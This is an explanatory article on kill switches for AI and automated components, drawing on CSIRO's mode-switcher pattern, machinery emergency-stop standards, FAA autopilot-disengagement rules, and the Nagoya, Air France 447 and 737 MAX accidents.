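# Kill Switches for AI Components: Shutting Off an Autopilot or Another AI Function

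## What a kill switch for an AI component is

A kill switch for an AI component is a control that immediately stops one AI function, outside the normal shutdown procedure, while the rest of the system keeps working or comes to rest safely. An AI component is the part of a larger system whose outputs come from an AI model or an automated decision function, such as an aircraft's autopilot, a car's driving software, or a software agent (a program in which an AI model carries out tasks such as sending emails or changing files). The idea and most of its exact terms come from the red emergency button on factory machines. Shutting off an AI component is harder than cutting power to a saw, which soon stops moving. When an autopilot is shut off, the aircraft is still in the air and somebody has to fly it.

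### The CSIRO pattern

CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes such a switch in *AI Mode Switcher*, an entry in its catalogue of design patterns, which are reusable solutions to recurring problems in software engineering. The pattern lets people turn an AI component on and off when they need to. Designers usually settle in advance which decisions a system leaves to AI, but the mode switcher lets the end user or the operator choose while the system is running. CSIRO likens it to a kill switch that immediately shuts down the AI component and so stops its negative effects, for example by "turning off the automated driving system and disconnecting it from the internet".

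That example involves two separate actions. Turning off the driving system stops its commands to the steering, brakes and motor. Disconnecting it from the internet stops its traffic with remote servers, which may include harmful instructions but also help from a remote operator. Either action can happen without the other, so the software may keep driving after it loses its connection, and the car may keep transmitting after the software is turned off.

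The pattern combines the switch with other controls. In critical situations, a human expert can approve or reject a decision before the system acts on it, for instance by skipping a route that the navigation system has proposed. A built-in guard lets the AI component start only under predefined conditions, such as its intended domain of use. Users have a channel for complaints and reports of near misses. Another mechanism, which CSIRO calls a fallback, returns the system to its state before the AI's decision. In vehicle engineering, "fallback" usually means the person or simpler system that takes control after the AI is shut off. Returning to an earlier state often works for a database entry, but it can't undo a collision after a car has changed lanes into another vehicle.

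CSIRO lists two benefits of the pattern. People trust a system more when they can switch off an AI whose recommendation they doubt, and they keep their autonomy because they can switch it off or override its decisions at any time. CSIRO also lists two drawbacks. Performance at each decision point depends heavily on the quality of the non-AI parts, and the pattern "might be problematic" in a real-time or near-real-time system, whose performance may suffer if someone keeps switching the component on and off. The second drawback deserves more weight than the single line it gets, because the pattern's own example, an automated car, is a real-time system. Even one switch-off can cause trouble if it happens in the middle of a bend and nobody is ready to steer.

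*Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) draws on a search of academic databases and Google for material up to 31 July 2022. The search yielded 205 academic items and 69 items of "grey" literature, meaning work that practitioners publish outside journals and books. The catalogue records what researchers proposed and what companies said they did, and for the mode switcher it includes no trial of whether the switch works in time. CSIRO describes the known uses only briefly. Drivers can enable, disable and override the features of Tesla's Autopilot, safety drivers can override Waymo's driving system, and a staff member can put Baidu's minibus into manual mode by braking. None of these descriptions mentions cutting an internet connection.

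### How it differs from similar controls

A normal shutdown is orderly. According to the European Commission's guide to the EU's Machinery Directive, every machine needs a normal stop control that brings it safely to a complete standstill, after which the energy supply to its actuators (the motors and cylinders that move it) must be off. The equivalent for a software component is to finish the current step, save its state and hand over its work. A kill switch gives up some of that order for speed and simplicity. It has to work for a frightened person who has never read the manual, and its designers accept that using it may damage the machine or lose a file.

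An override leaves the automatic function engaged. A driver who turns the wheel against a lane-keeping system overrides it if the system resumes steering once the driver lets go. In Baidu's minibus, braking causes a disengagement, which ends the automatic function's control and starts manual mode. The same movement can therefore be an override in one vehicle and a disengagement in another, and a driver who mistakes an override for a disengagement will believe the software is off while it is still on.

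A mode selector chooses how a machine will run. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires a lockable selector on machines whose modes need different protective measures. Each position must correspond to a single mode, and the selected mode overrides all others, "with the exception of the emergency stop". CSIRO's pattern combines the selector and the kill switch in one device, whereas the Regulation keeps the selector separate from the emergency stop and gives the stop priority. The Regulation's arrangement seems safer for a dangerous function. People routinely use a selector to turn functions both on and off, and a control that turns the AI back on as easily as off does little to prevent a hasty restart.

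Unlike a kill switch, which somebody must activate, a dead man's switch triggers when the operator stops acting, as when a train driver collapses and lets go of a spring-loaded handle. The Regulation calls a related device a hold-to-run control and requires it for many movements of lifting machinery. Such a control helps when the operator loses consciousness and a kill switch would be no use. It gives no protection when the operator is awake and holding the handle as instructed but fails to notice that the AI has made a mistake.

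### The emergency stop and its three categories

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the current edition of the standard ISO 13850, defines a machine's emergency stop as a function, started by a single human action, that averts or reduces hazards to people, machinery or work in progress. The stop must always be available and override every other function in every operating mode, but it must not impair protective functions such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. The stop command must stay in effect until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset must not start the machine. An earlier edition, *Safety of machinery* (2006), which replaced the first edition of 1996, added the requirements for manual reset and for a device that latches mechanically.

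The 2015 edition of ISO's emergency stop standard requires designers to work out the consequences of a stop in advance, so that a person deciding whether to press the button need not consider what will happen next. This is feasible for a lathe but especially hard for AI. A passenger in an automated car may have no idea whether the car will brake, coast or drift out of its lane after the driving software goes off. A kill switch for that software would meet ISO's requirement only if a sound fallback existed for every situation in which someone might press it.

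The standard treats the emergency stop as a complement to guards and other safeguards, never a substitute, and exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The Commission's guide gives the example of a machine that would lose stability or break up if it stopped much faster than normal. Aircraft cannot stop at all in flight, so aviation rules require a quick way to disconnect the autopilot and return control to the pilot.

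Pressing the button is distinct from the manner of stopping, and Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* calls it a common misconception that the terms are equivalent. The three manners of stopping, called "stop categories", come from IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. IEC (2016) revised the standard's emergency stop provisions in its sixth edition. The definitions below follow Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?*, and the last column follows *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the industrial sensor manufacturer wenglor.

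| Stop category | Power to the actuators | Kind of stop | Use in the event of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off immediately | Uncontrolled | Allowed |
| 1 | On until the machine has stopped, then off | Controlled | Allowed |
| 2 | On during and after the stop | Controlled | Not allowed |

Under ISO 13850, stopping a machine "in an appropriate manner" includes selecting a stop category. Category 2 is excluded for emergency stops, so the designer chooses between categories 0 and 1. In a category 2 stop, the machine stays powered and only its control system keeps it still, so a fault there could set it moving again. The Commission's guide raises this danger for what it calls an operational stop, which leaves the power on for a quick restart, so the Directive requires the machine to monitor and maintain its standstill.

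The choice between the other two depends on what the machine does when it loses power. If it comes to rest quickly and harmlessly, category 0 is enough. If it needs its motors or brakes to stop, category 1 keeps them powered until it has stopped. The Commission adds that some components may need power even after the stop, to keep raised parts from falling, and that cooling systems or dust extractors should keep running where safety depends on them.

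A category 1 stop poses a problem for an AI component that it does not pose for a lathe. Someone or something has to control the stop while the power is still on, and in an automated car that is usually the driving software, which the switch has just turned off. A controlled stop therefore needs a second controller, independent enough to work when the first is faulty or unresponsive.

### From noticing the danger to taking over

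A system goes from the first sign of trouble to a safe state in five steps: detection, decision, signal, cut and fallback. A person or a monitoring program detects that the component is misbehaving. The person, or a rule in the monitor, decides to stop it. The button or monitor then sends a signal to the cut point, where the switch breaks the chain from the component's decision to its effect. Finally, the fallback takes control and brings the system to a safe state, where it can remain without causing unacceptable harm.

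ISO divides emergency stop equipment into input, processing and output elements, which correspond to the middle of the chain, from the pressed button to the cut. An ordinary emergency stop leaves detection and decision to the human operator, and its fallback is often just friction. AI components make both detection and fallback harder. A wrong output can look plausible, as a smooth but incorrect steering command does, and the component's task may still need doing after the component is shut off.

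If any step fails, the whole chain fails. A driver may notice a problem too late, or notice in time but hesitate. A radio command may never arrive, or it may stop one copy of a program while another keeps running. The shutdown may also succeed but return control to a driver who is asleep. The Machinery Regulation addresses part of the signal problem by requiring that an interrupted power supply or network connection not lead to a hazardous situation. Such an interruption also must not prevent a machine from stopping after someone has given the stop command. Where machines work together, the Regulation requires their stop controls to be able to halt related equipment too, if its continued operation could be dangerous.

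### What ends with the component and what does not

CSIRO's description moves in one step from shutting down the AI component to stopping its negative effects. That inference holds for only some effects.

Some effects of an AI component end when it is shut off because they depend on its continuous output. Driving software stops issuing steering commands, a recommendation system stops ranking job applicants, and an agent stops writing emails. The switch immediately and completely stops any further harm of this kind.

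Other effects continue through momentum or stored state. A heavy machine axis keeps turning after its motor loses power, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions BDDA250D*, part of the documentation for an industrial drive, warns people to stay out of the zone of operation while it coasts down. The Machinery Regulation requires that any energy left in a machine's circuits after isolation can dissipate without risk to people, and that a stopped part must not drift dangerously from its position. In software, a motor controller may hold the last value it received, so that a command to accelerate stays in effect after the program that issued it has stopped. A queue may still contain jobs that an agent added a minute earlier. The switch can deal with these effects only if its designer has found each source of momentum or stored state and provided a way to brake, drain or clear it.

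Shutting off a component can't undo actions that have already taken effect outside the system, such as a delivered email, a completed payment, or a dose of medicine in a patient's bloodstream. People can sometimes compensate by sending a correction or asking for the money back, but that is new work and it may fail. CSIRO's mechanism for returning a system to its earlier state can help only with stored state that the system itself controls.

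One action can have several kinds of effects. If an agent is shut off while deleting files on a company's server, it will start no new deletions, but those already queued may still run, and a customer may already have missed a delivery because of the lost files.

### A car at 30 metres per second

Numbers make the point about momentum clearer. Suppose that an automated car travels at 30 m/s, or 108 km/h, when its driving software begins to misbehave. Suppose also that 1.5 seconds pass between the first sign of trouble and the moment when the brakes take full effect, and that the car then slows at a constant 6 m/s². With speed *v*, delay *t* and deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is

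*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a* = 30 × 1.5 + 30²/(2 × 6) = 45 m + 75 m = 120 m.

The car travels 45 m at full speed during the 1.5-second delay, then another 75 m during 5 seconds of braking, for a total of 6.5 seconds.

The delay covers all the steps from detection to the start of braking, and the switch itself may account for little of it. Suppose a person takes 0.7 seconds to notice the problem and 0.5 seconds to decide and press the button, and the signal, the cut and the build-up of brake pressure take another 0.3 seconds. The car travels 3 m in each tenth of a second, so the delay adds 45 m to the 75 m needed for braking. A switch and brakes that acted instantly would shorten the 120 m total by 9 m, while a monitor that detected the fault and acted in 0.2 seconds, in place of the person, would shorten it by 30 m.

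All of this assumes that something applies the brakes. If the switch only turns off the driving software, and we ignore air drag and friction, the car keeps its speed of 30 m/s indefinitely. It passes the 120 m mark after four seconds, and at 6.5 seconds, when the braked car would have stopped, it has traveled 195 m. Real cars slow down when they coast, but with an assumed constant deceleration of 0.5 m/s², the car would still roll for another 900 m after the delay and take a minute to stop. A downhill slope of about 5% would cancel that deceleration. If the motor controller holds the last command it received, the car might speed up.

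Nobody is steering in the meantime, either. At this speed, a car pointed one degree away from the direction of its lane drifts sideways by about half a metre every second, so it can leave the lane well before it has slowed much.

Switching off the software alone resembles a category 0 stop on a machine with enormous momentum and no automatic brake. Some machines, including many amusement rides, have brakes that electrical power holds open, so a loss of power applies them. Such brakes would suit a car on a motorway poorly, because braking hard without steering creates a new danger and stopping in the middle lane is dangerous too. The car needs something closer to a category 1 stop, in which a driver or a separate controller uses working brakes and steering to bring it to a stable, stopped state, which engineers of automated vehicles call a minimal risk condition. The switch must therefore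 cut off the faulty software's access to the brakes and steering while keeping both powered for whoever or whatever takes over.

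## How pilots disconnect an aircraft autopilot

Most autopilots on certified airliners are conventional control systems, not models that learned their behaviour from data. Sensors measure the aircraft's attitude, speed and position, computers compare the measurements with the chosen heading, height or descent path, and servo motors move the control surfaces to reduce the difference. Their shutdown rules are relevant to AI components because they are unusually detailed. Aviation regulators specify where the switch should go, how much of a jolt switching off is allowed to cause and what to do if the switch fails, none of which CSIRO's pattern specifies.

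The US rule for large airliners is section 25.1329 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR's *Flight guidance system*), whose current version dates from April 2006. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, describes an acceptable way to comply in advisory circular AC 25.1329-1C, FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014). Manufacturers must meet the rule, but they may propose another way of doing so because the circular is not binding. Both documents cover the autopilot, the automatic thrust control ("autothrust"), and the flight director, a display that shows pilots how to steer but does not move the controls.

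### The button, the warning and the takeover

The rule requires a quick disengagement control for each pilot on the control wheel or its equivalent, such as a sidestick. A pilot must be able to operate it with one hand on the wheel and the other on the thrust levers. The FAA adds that the pilot should be able to find it without looking and reach it with a finger or thumb without changing grip. Pressing it should not nudge the wheel, because that would disturb the aircraft just as the pilot takes over. Designers should also make accidental presses unlikely. They should allow for a pilot who is holding the wheel far over or pulling hard on it and may need the other hand to press the button.

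An older version of the rule, which still appears in FAA's *Automatic pilot system* (2022), called these buttons "quick release (emergency) controls". The current rule drops the word "emergency", and the circular says the button is meant to give the crew a "routine and intuitive means" of disengagement. A factory worker might never press the red button on a machine, but pilots use the autopilot button routinely, often to land by hand, so they know where it is and what it does, and they would soon notice if it stopped working.

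Autothrust has its own button on the thrust levers, so a pilot can shut off either autothrust or the autopilot and keep the other. However, similar controls in the same area can cause mistakes. The FAA gives the example of pilots who moved between aircraft types and confused the autothrust disengagement button, which returns control of thrust to the pilot, with the takeoff/go-around button, which commands the system to abandon the landing and climb.

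When the autopilot disconnects, both pilots must get a visual and an audible warning that differ from every other warning in the cockpit. This applies even if one of them has just pressed the disconnect button, because somebody has to take manual control immediately and both need to know it. The sound should last long enough for the crew to recognise it but not drown out their conversation, and a pilot can usually silence it by pressing the same button again. The loss of autothrust requires only a caution, one level below a warning, which means the crew must be aware of it immediately but can correct it later. The position of a switch does not count as an indication of what the system is doing, because a switch can stay at "on" after its function has failed.

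Putting the disconnect button on the control wheel solves much of the takeover problem, because the pilot who presses it already has a hand on the wheel and is in a position to fly the aircraft. That advantage disappears when the autopilot disconnects itself, because both pilots may have their hands off the controls.

### Limits on the jolt

When an autopilot disconnects, it may leave a force unopposed. If it has been holding the wings level against the weight of extra fuel on one side, the aircraft will start to roll when the servo disengages. The rule calls such a disturbance a transient and defines it as a change in the controls or flight path that neither the crew's actions nor the weather explains.

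In normal conditions, the rule allows a disengagement to cause no more than a minor transient, which does not significantly reduce safety margins and which the crew can easily handle. A minor transient may add slightly to the crew's workload or cause passengers some physical discomfort. The rule allows a significant transient only in "rare normal" conditions, such as severe turbulence or ice on one wing, and in "non-normal" conditions, which usually involve a failure. A significant transient may significantly reduce safety margins and cause non-fatal injuries, but recovery must not require exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

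This standard is more useful than a bare requirement to stop quickly, because it accounts for the harm a shutdown can do and limits that harm according to the situation. An engineer can also test it by disengaging the autopilot in a range of conditions and recording the aircraft's acceleration, pitch and roll. A transient includes only the disturbance that the disengagement itself causes, so it does not include a climb that occurs because the pilot then pulls the nose up too far.

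### Disengaging by force

In an emergency, pilots may push or pull against the autopilot instead of pressing the disconnect button. This counts as an override until the autopilot disengages. *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (2006), an article in the trade publication AIN, describes an incident in which an aircraft underwent a 2.3 g pitch upset and then several oscillations, with four injuries in the cabin. The incident led the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, to recommend certification standards to prevent such upsets. Professional crews learn that only one pilot, human or automatic, should fly at a time, but in every case that the board and human-factors researchers studied, pilots had grabbed the controls with the autopilot still connected.

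One remedy is to make the autopilot disengage when a pilot applies enough force to the controls to show a clear intention to overpower it. The FAA reports that a threshold of 25 pounds at the column or wheel, roughly the weight of 11 kg, has proved suitable on some aircraft types outside the approach. A lower threshold would let a pilot disconnect the autopilot by bumping the column while climbing into the seat. On some aircraft, regulators have accepted higher thresholds for approach, landing and go-around, when an unintended disconnection would be more dangerous because the aircraft is close to the ground.

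This remedy has a gap, because the force that disengages the autopilot may differ from the force that moves the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose. A pilot may therefore push hard enough to change the aircraft's path without disengaging the autopilot. The rule addresses this by forbidding the autopilot to create a potential hazard when the crew applies an override force. According to the circular, this covers a small force that a pilot applies slowly and for a long time, perhaps to "assist" the autopilot in a manoeuvre, as well as the sudden release of that force.

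Manufacturers may also build an autopilot that never disengages when the pilot applies force to the controls, provided that overriding it creates no hazard. To check this design, a test pilot overrides the autopilot for an extended period, then presses the disconnect button and measures the resulting jolt. If the autopilot is designed to disengage under force, the pilot applies force to each axis at progressively faster rates, since a slow push and a sudden one may have different results. For helicopters, eCFR's *Automatic pilot and flight guidance system* requires that one pilot be able to overpower the autopilot and control the aircraft.

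### An aircraft out of trim

The most dangerous force an autopilot can hide is a large trim load. A typical airliner's tail has a horizontal stabilizer, a big surface whose angle changes slowly, with a smaller elevator at its rear edge for quick corrections. If the elevator has to stay deflected for long, the automatic trim turns the stabilizer to carry the load so that the elevator can return to neutral. A pilot can let go of the column when the aircraft is in trim and the nose stays roughly where it is, but when the aircraft is badly out of trim, the pilot has to push or pull hard to keep the nose still and may run out of elevator travel.

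An engaged autopilot can make an out-of-trim aircraft appear to fly normally. The FAA lists several conditions an autopilot may compensate for, including ice on one wing, uneven fuel, uneven thrust and a failed automatic stabilizer trim. It may keep compensating until it has no control authority left in one direction. If it then disengages, the aircraft rolls or pitches abruptly while the crew is unprepared, and pilots have lost control this way.

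The FAA's solution is to alert the crew before the autopilot disengages, an approach nicknamed "bark before bite". The alert should come early enough for a pilot to take hold of the controls, disconnect the autopilot deliberately and correct the trim. The FAA prefers that the autopilot stay engaged until the pilot disconnects it. If a design does disengage the autopilot automatically because the aircraft is too far out of trim, the alert must come early enough for the crew to recognise the problem and act before that happens. Designers must set the alert threshold carefully, because crews start to ignore an alert that sounds too often.

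A kill switch that cuts off an AI component at the first sign of trouble could therefore make matters worse if the component has been holding something in balance. A short warning lets the fallback prepare, but it also delays the shutoff, and a warning of several seconds would be useless if the component were steering toward the ground.

### When the button does not work

The rule requires manufacturers to assess what would happen if a pilot pressed the button and the autopilot stayed on. If the assessment shows that a backup is needed, they must consider whether it is independent of the main button, whether each pilot can readily reach it, and whether it could fail unnoticed. The FAA has accepted three backups: moving the engagement control to "off", using the disengage bar on the panel where pilots select autopilot modes, and operating the trim switch on the control wheel.

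The FAA does not accept circuit breakers as a way to disengage the autopilot. The circular gives no reason, but its other criteria suggest several. A breaker is meant to protect wiring from excess current, and a pilot may have to find the right one among many similar breakers, some of them out of reach. Pulling it may also cut power to equipment the pilot still needs. Cutting the power would stop the autopilot in most cases, so the FAA presumably objects because a pilot under pressure might not be able to do it in time and without side effects.

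Manufacturers can instead show that the crew could land the aircraft by hand with the autopilot still engaged. The FAA asks them to prove this in a flight test that continues through approach, landing and the roll along the runway. The test checks whether the pilots could land safely if the disconnect switch failed. Emergency buttons on simple machines rarely get such a test.

Even when it works, an autopilot disconnect button turns off only the functions it controls. On the Boeing 737 MAX, for instance, a separate automatic function moved the stabilizer while pilots were flying by hand.

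### How much time the tests allow

Test pilots know a failure is coming, so the FAA builds delays into the tests to represent a crew that does not expect one. An engineer introduces a fault, the pilot recognises its effects, and the pilot may start to recover only after a set reaction time. For a "hardover", a sudden and strong false command, recognition should normally take at least one second. The FAA does not count movement of the column or wheel as a recognition cue, so the pilot must notice the aircraft's motion or an alert. The reaction time depends on the phase of flight.

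| Phase of flight | Assumed delay after recognition |
|---|---|
| Climb, cruise, descent and holding | 3 seconds |
| Manoeuvring | 1 second |
| Approach | 1 second |
| Final phase of landing, for example below 80 feet | None |

The shorter times rest on the assumption that pilots watch the aircraft closely near the ground. A rough calculation shows how much depends on it. Take an aircraft on a 3-degree approach at 150 knots, sinking at 4 m/s, and suppose that a fault adds a downward acceleration of 2 m/s². After *t* seconds it has lost 4*t* + *t*² metres and is sinking at 4 + 2*t* m/s. If the pilot then pulls up at 5 m/s², close to the 0.5 g that the FAA treats as the maximum for this recovery, the total loss of height is

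*h* = 4*t* + *t*² + (4 + 2*t*)²/(2 × 5).

With one second for recognition and one for reaction, *t* is 2 and the aircraft loses about 18 m. With the three-second reaction time for cruise, *t* is 4 and it loses about 46 m. The FAA uses measured height losses to set the lowest height at which crews may use the autopilot. If the autopilot lacks protection against failures, that height for an approach without vertical guidance is typically 50 feet or twice the measured loss, whichever is greater.

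A "slowover" is harder to notice because the aircraft drifts from its path too gently for anyone to feel. The FAA acknowledges that a sideways deviation in cruise may go unrecognised for a significant time unless an alert sounds. The three seconds are counted only from when the pilot recognises the problem, so they don't limit this delay. A plausible but wrong output from an AI component resembles a slowover more than a hardover. The times in the table also describe trained pilots at their posts, so they don't apply to a car driver who has been reading.

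### China Airlines 140: fighting an engaged autopilot

On 26 April 1994 China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300 from Taipei, was approaching Nagoya in Japan. This account comes from the Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996). The first officer had disengaged both autopilots and was flying by hand. At 11:14:05 UTC (20:14:05 local time), at about 1,070 feet, he accidentally triggered the "go lever", which put the aircraft into go-around mode and increased the thrust. The captain told him to disengage it. The aircraft levelled off above its descent path, and the first officer pushed the nose down to return to it.

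Both autopilots came on almost simultaneously at 11:14:18. The investigators found no clear record on the cockpit voice recorder of either pilot saying that he meant to use them. The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R* explains that the aircraft was still in go-around mode, so the autopilot drove the stabilizer nose-up to compensate for the first officer's forward pressure. The stabilizer moved from −5.3° to −12.3°, close to its nose-up limit, in about 18 seconds, while the elevator moved toward nose-down. The captain warned the first officer twice that the aircraft was in go-around mode.

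The crew used the autopilots for only about 30 seconds, until roughly 11:14:48, and the aircraft flew for almost another minute. The stabilizer stayed at −12.3° for more than 20 seconds after the autopilots were off. At 11:15:02, at about 510 feet, the captain took over, with the elevator close to its nose-down limit. Nine seconds later the thrust levers moved far forward and the aircraft began to climb steeply. Its speed fell rapidly, and the stall warning sounded at 11:15:25. The aircraft peaked at about 1,730 feet, then its nose dropped and it crashed beside the runway at about 11:15:45. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

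If the crew had disconnected the autopilots within a second or two, the stabilizer would have been near its original setting and the first officer could have continued by hand. After 18 seconds, disconnecting them still stopped further automatic trimming, but the danger now came from the position of the stabilizer on the tail, which disconnecting did not correct. Somebody also had to notice that position and wind the stabilizer back.

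According to FlightGlobal's *Japan blames Airbus and China Airlines for 1994 Nagoya airport*, the Japanese investigators criticised the design of the flight-control computers as well as pilot error and poor training. The criticism of the design seems well founded, because pushing forward is the natural response to a nose that will not come down, and on this aircraft that push led the automatic trim to build up an opposing load. Today's circular gives almost the same sequence as an example of what designers should avoid, with automatic trim working against a pilot's override and causing unacceptable motion once the autopilot disengages.

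The mode displays did not prevent the crash at Nagoya either. The captain knew which mode the aircraft was in and said so, but the crew did not get it out of that mode in time. The FAA notes that pilots with a high workload may miss a displayed mode change, and it recommends an additional alert where the consequences would be serious. A simpler way to exit the mode might have helped the Nagoya crew more than an alert.

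### Air France 447: an autopilot that disconnected itself

Autopilots also shut themselves off, for instance when a sensor fails or the aircraft accelerates in an unusual way. The FAA asks manufacturers to evaluate, in each case, the disturbance to the aircraft's control or flight path, the warning and the pilot's workload during recovery. The loss of Air France flight 447 on 1 June 2009 shows how much can go wrong after an autopilot disconnects. The French accident investigation bureau (BEA) reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report* (2012), again with times in UTC.

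The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at about 35,000 feet. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were at the controls. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrust. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that help measure airspeed, and the speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The flight controls also switched to a backup mode with fewer automatic protections. The copilot in the right-hand seat, who was the pilot flying, said "I have the controls".

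The aircraft began to roll to the right. The pilot flying corrected by moving the stick sideways, more or less from stop to stop, and pulled back, which raised the nose to 11° within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed and lost speed. The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds, but by the time it recovered the aircraft was about 50 knots slower. At 2:10:51, 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle to keep producing enough lift, and the remedy is to lower the nose. He selected full thrust and kept making nose-up inputs. The stabilizer moved from 3° to 13° nose-up in about a minute and stayed there.

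When the captain returned at about 2:11:42, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. Soon afterwards the measured speeds became invalid and the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot at the controls later pushed the nose down, the speeds became valid again and the warning resumed. A confused pilot could easily have concluded that pushing forward was the mistake. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

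The autopilot disconnected correctly when its speed data became unreliable, and a pilot promptly took over, so a longer or shorter reaction delay in the certification tests would have made no difference here. Those delays represent a pilot who is surprised and does nothing for a few seconds, not one who quickly does the wrong thing. The BEA's list of causes includes control inputs that destabilised the flight path, the crew's failure to connect the loss of speed indications with the right procedure, and their failure to recognise the stall.

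The blocked probes that caused the autopilot to disconnect also deprived the pilots of reliable speed readings, which weakened the fallback just when the aircraft needed it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, one fault that disables several supposedly independent parts. Keeping the autopilot engaged would not have been a simple fix, because it would have been flying on false speeds.

AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, a news account of the investigation, emphasises that neither copilot had learned to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude, where the airspeed fault occurred. The BEA's training records show that both men had practised for the fault itself in a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed during the 2008–2009 training season, and the copilot who was flying had completed his simulator training four months before the accident. AVweb's claim that neither had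 learned to fly with doubtful airspeed readings therefore needs qualifying.

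## Which part of the system the switch cuts

In an autopilot system, sensors send data to a component, which computes a command and sends it to an actuator. The disconnect button breaks this chain at one link. Designers can put the break at any link, and their choice determines what stops, what keeps running, and what the operator loses along with the faulty function.

| Cut point | What stops | What keeps running | How fast it acts | What else is lost |
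|---|---|---|---|---|
| The component's inputs | The flow of fresh data | The component, perhaps on old or empty data, and its control of the actuators | Unpredictable, because it depends on how the component handles missing data | Other functions that use the same sensors, if the cut is at the sensor |
| A gate on its outputs | Its commands, before they reach the actuators | The component, the sensors and the actuators | Usually a small fraction of a second | Little, if the gate covers every output and blocks nothing else |
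| Power to the actuator | Powered movement, whoever commands it | The component, which may go on issuing commands | The driving force ends at once, but the moving part may coast or stay in a bad position | Every other function that uses the actuator, often including manual control |
| Power to the whole machine | Everything that depends on that power | Momentum, stored energy and parts with their own batteries | The power goes at once, but the machine may take long to come to rest | Steering and brake assistance, lights, displays, alarms and records of the fault |

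### Cutting the inputs

Cutting the input is the least certain of the four methods. Driving software that loses its camera feed may stop sending commands, keep using the last image, or treat a black frame as an empty road. The cut works only if the software detects that data is missing and responds safely.

The Boeing 737 MAX has a mechanism of this kind. The units that process air data can mark a value as invalid. Systems that receive a marked value don't use it, and the pilot's display shows a flag in place of the number. Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB) describes the mechanism in *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), which covers the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019.

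On flight 302, this mechanism did not catch a faulty sensor, a vane that measured the angle of attack (the angle at which the aircraft meets the air). The unit checked for a signal of zero volts, an abnormal amplitude, and a vane angle beyond the mechanical stops. These checks could catch a broken signal but not a false reading that was electrically normal. Shortly after takeoff, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5° while the right one showed about 15°, and the aircraft's systems kept using the left value. Marking the left reading invalid would have removed the captain's airspeed and altitude from his display, because the same unit used that reading to calculate both.

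### A model that runs without effect

A gate on the outputs, when closed, blocks the component's commands from reaching the actuators. The model still reads the sensors and computes commands, which engineers can compare with what the human driver did. However, a screen that shows the model's planned path may look the same whether the gate is open or closed, which can mislead the driver. The screen should therefore take its on/off indication from the gate, not from the model.

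A motor controller may hold the last command it received, so the gate has to replace the commands it blocks with either a neutral command or the fallback's commands. Stopping the program outright creates the same problem, because a program that has crashed or been killed can't send a final command to release the steering.

A component behind a closed gate can also build up a large error. Suppose that a speed controller has a target of 25 m/s while a human driver holds the car at 20 m/s. For every second that passes, the controller adds 0.1 m/s² to the acceleration it demands for each metre per second of shortfall. After ten seconds the accumulated demand is

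0.1 × 5 × 10 = 5 m/s².

If the gate then opens, the car lunges forward. Designers can prevent this by resetting the controller's memory before the gate opens, or by making the controller follow the driver's actual commands while the gate is closed.

A gate also has to cover every output. If it blocks only steering commands, the same software can still brake the car or send messages. Revoking a software agent's credentials works like an output gate, because the model can still produce requests but other systems refuse them.

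### Several functions, one actuator

Removing power from the actuator works even when the fault lies beyond the gate, for example in a damaged wire that drives the motor directly. This is a category 0 stop applied to one part of the machine, so a part that needs power to return to a safe position stays where it is. Cutting power to the whole machine is even simpler and suits a bench saw, but in a moving car it could disable the systems the driver needs to stop.

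Shutting off one function without affecting others is hardest when they share an actuator. Their commands are combined in a computer, in the wiring or at the motor. A switch placed before that point can block one function and leave the others working, but it can't stop a fault that arises after it. A switch placed after that point reliably stops the faulty function, but it also disables the actuator for the other functions and for the person who is supposed to take over.

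### Why disconnecting the autopilot did not stop MCAS

The 737 MAX used a single electric motor to move its stabilizer. Pilots controlled the motor with thumb switches on the control wheels, the autopilot also used it, and the Speed Trim System used it when the autopilot was off. The Speed Trim System included the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) describes MCAS as improving the aircraft's handling at certain speeds and angles of attack. MCAS was a fixed control law, not a learned model. When the angle of attack was too high, it turned the stabilizer to push the nose down, so that a pilot had to pull harder to bring the aircraft closer to a stall.

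Disconnecting the autopilot could not stop MCAS, because MCAS worked only while the autopilot was off. It also required the flaps to be up and the angle of attack to exceed a threshold. As delivered, it took that angle from the sensor on one side of the aircraft, and the side normally alternated from flight to flight.

In EAIB's reconstruction of flight 302, all these conditions were met after one sensor failed. The crew engaged the autopilot on the third attempt, at 05:39:23 UTC. The sensor's false angle reading led a computer to calculate too high a minimum speed, so the autopilot lowered the nose to accelerate, and the aircraft eventually began to descend. The autopilot disconnected itself at 05:39:56 because the aircraft was not climbing as commanded. Four seconds later the flaps were fully up. With the autopilot no longer blocking MCAS, the same false reading triggered it, and it started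 to push the nose down.

Pulling back on the control column, a pilot's natural reaction to a falling nose, did not stop MCAS on the 737 MAX. All 737s have column cutout switches, which act as an output gate by interrupting electrical nose-down trim commands when the pilot pulls back. MCAS had to trim the nose down while the pilot was pulling, so the MAX design bypassed this gate whenever MCAS was active.

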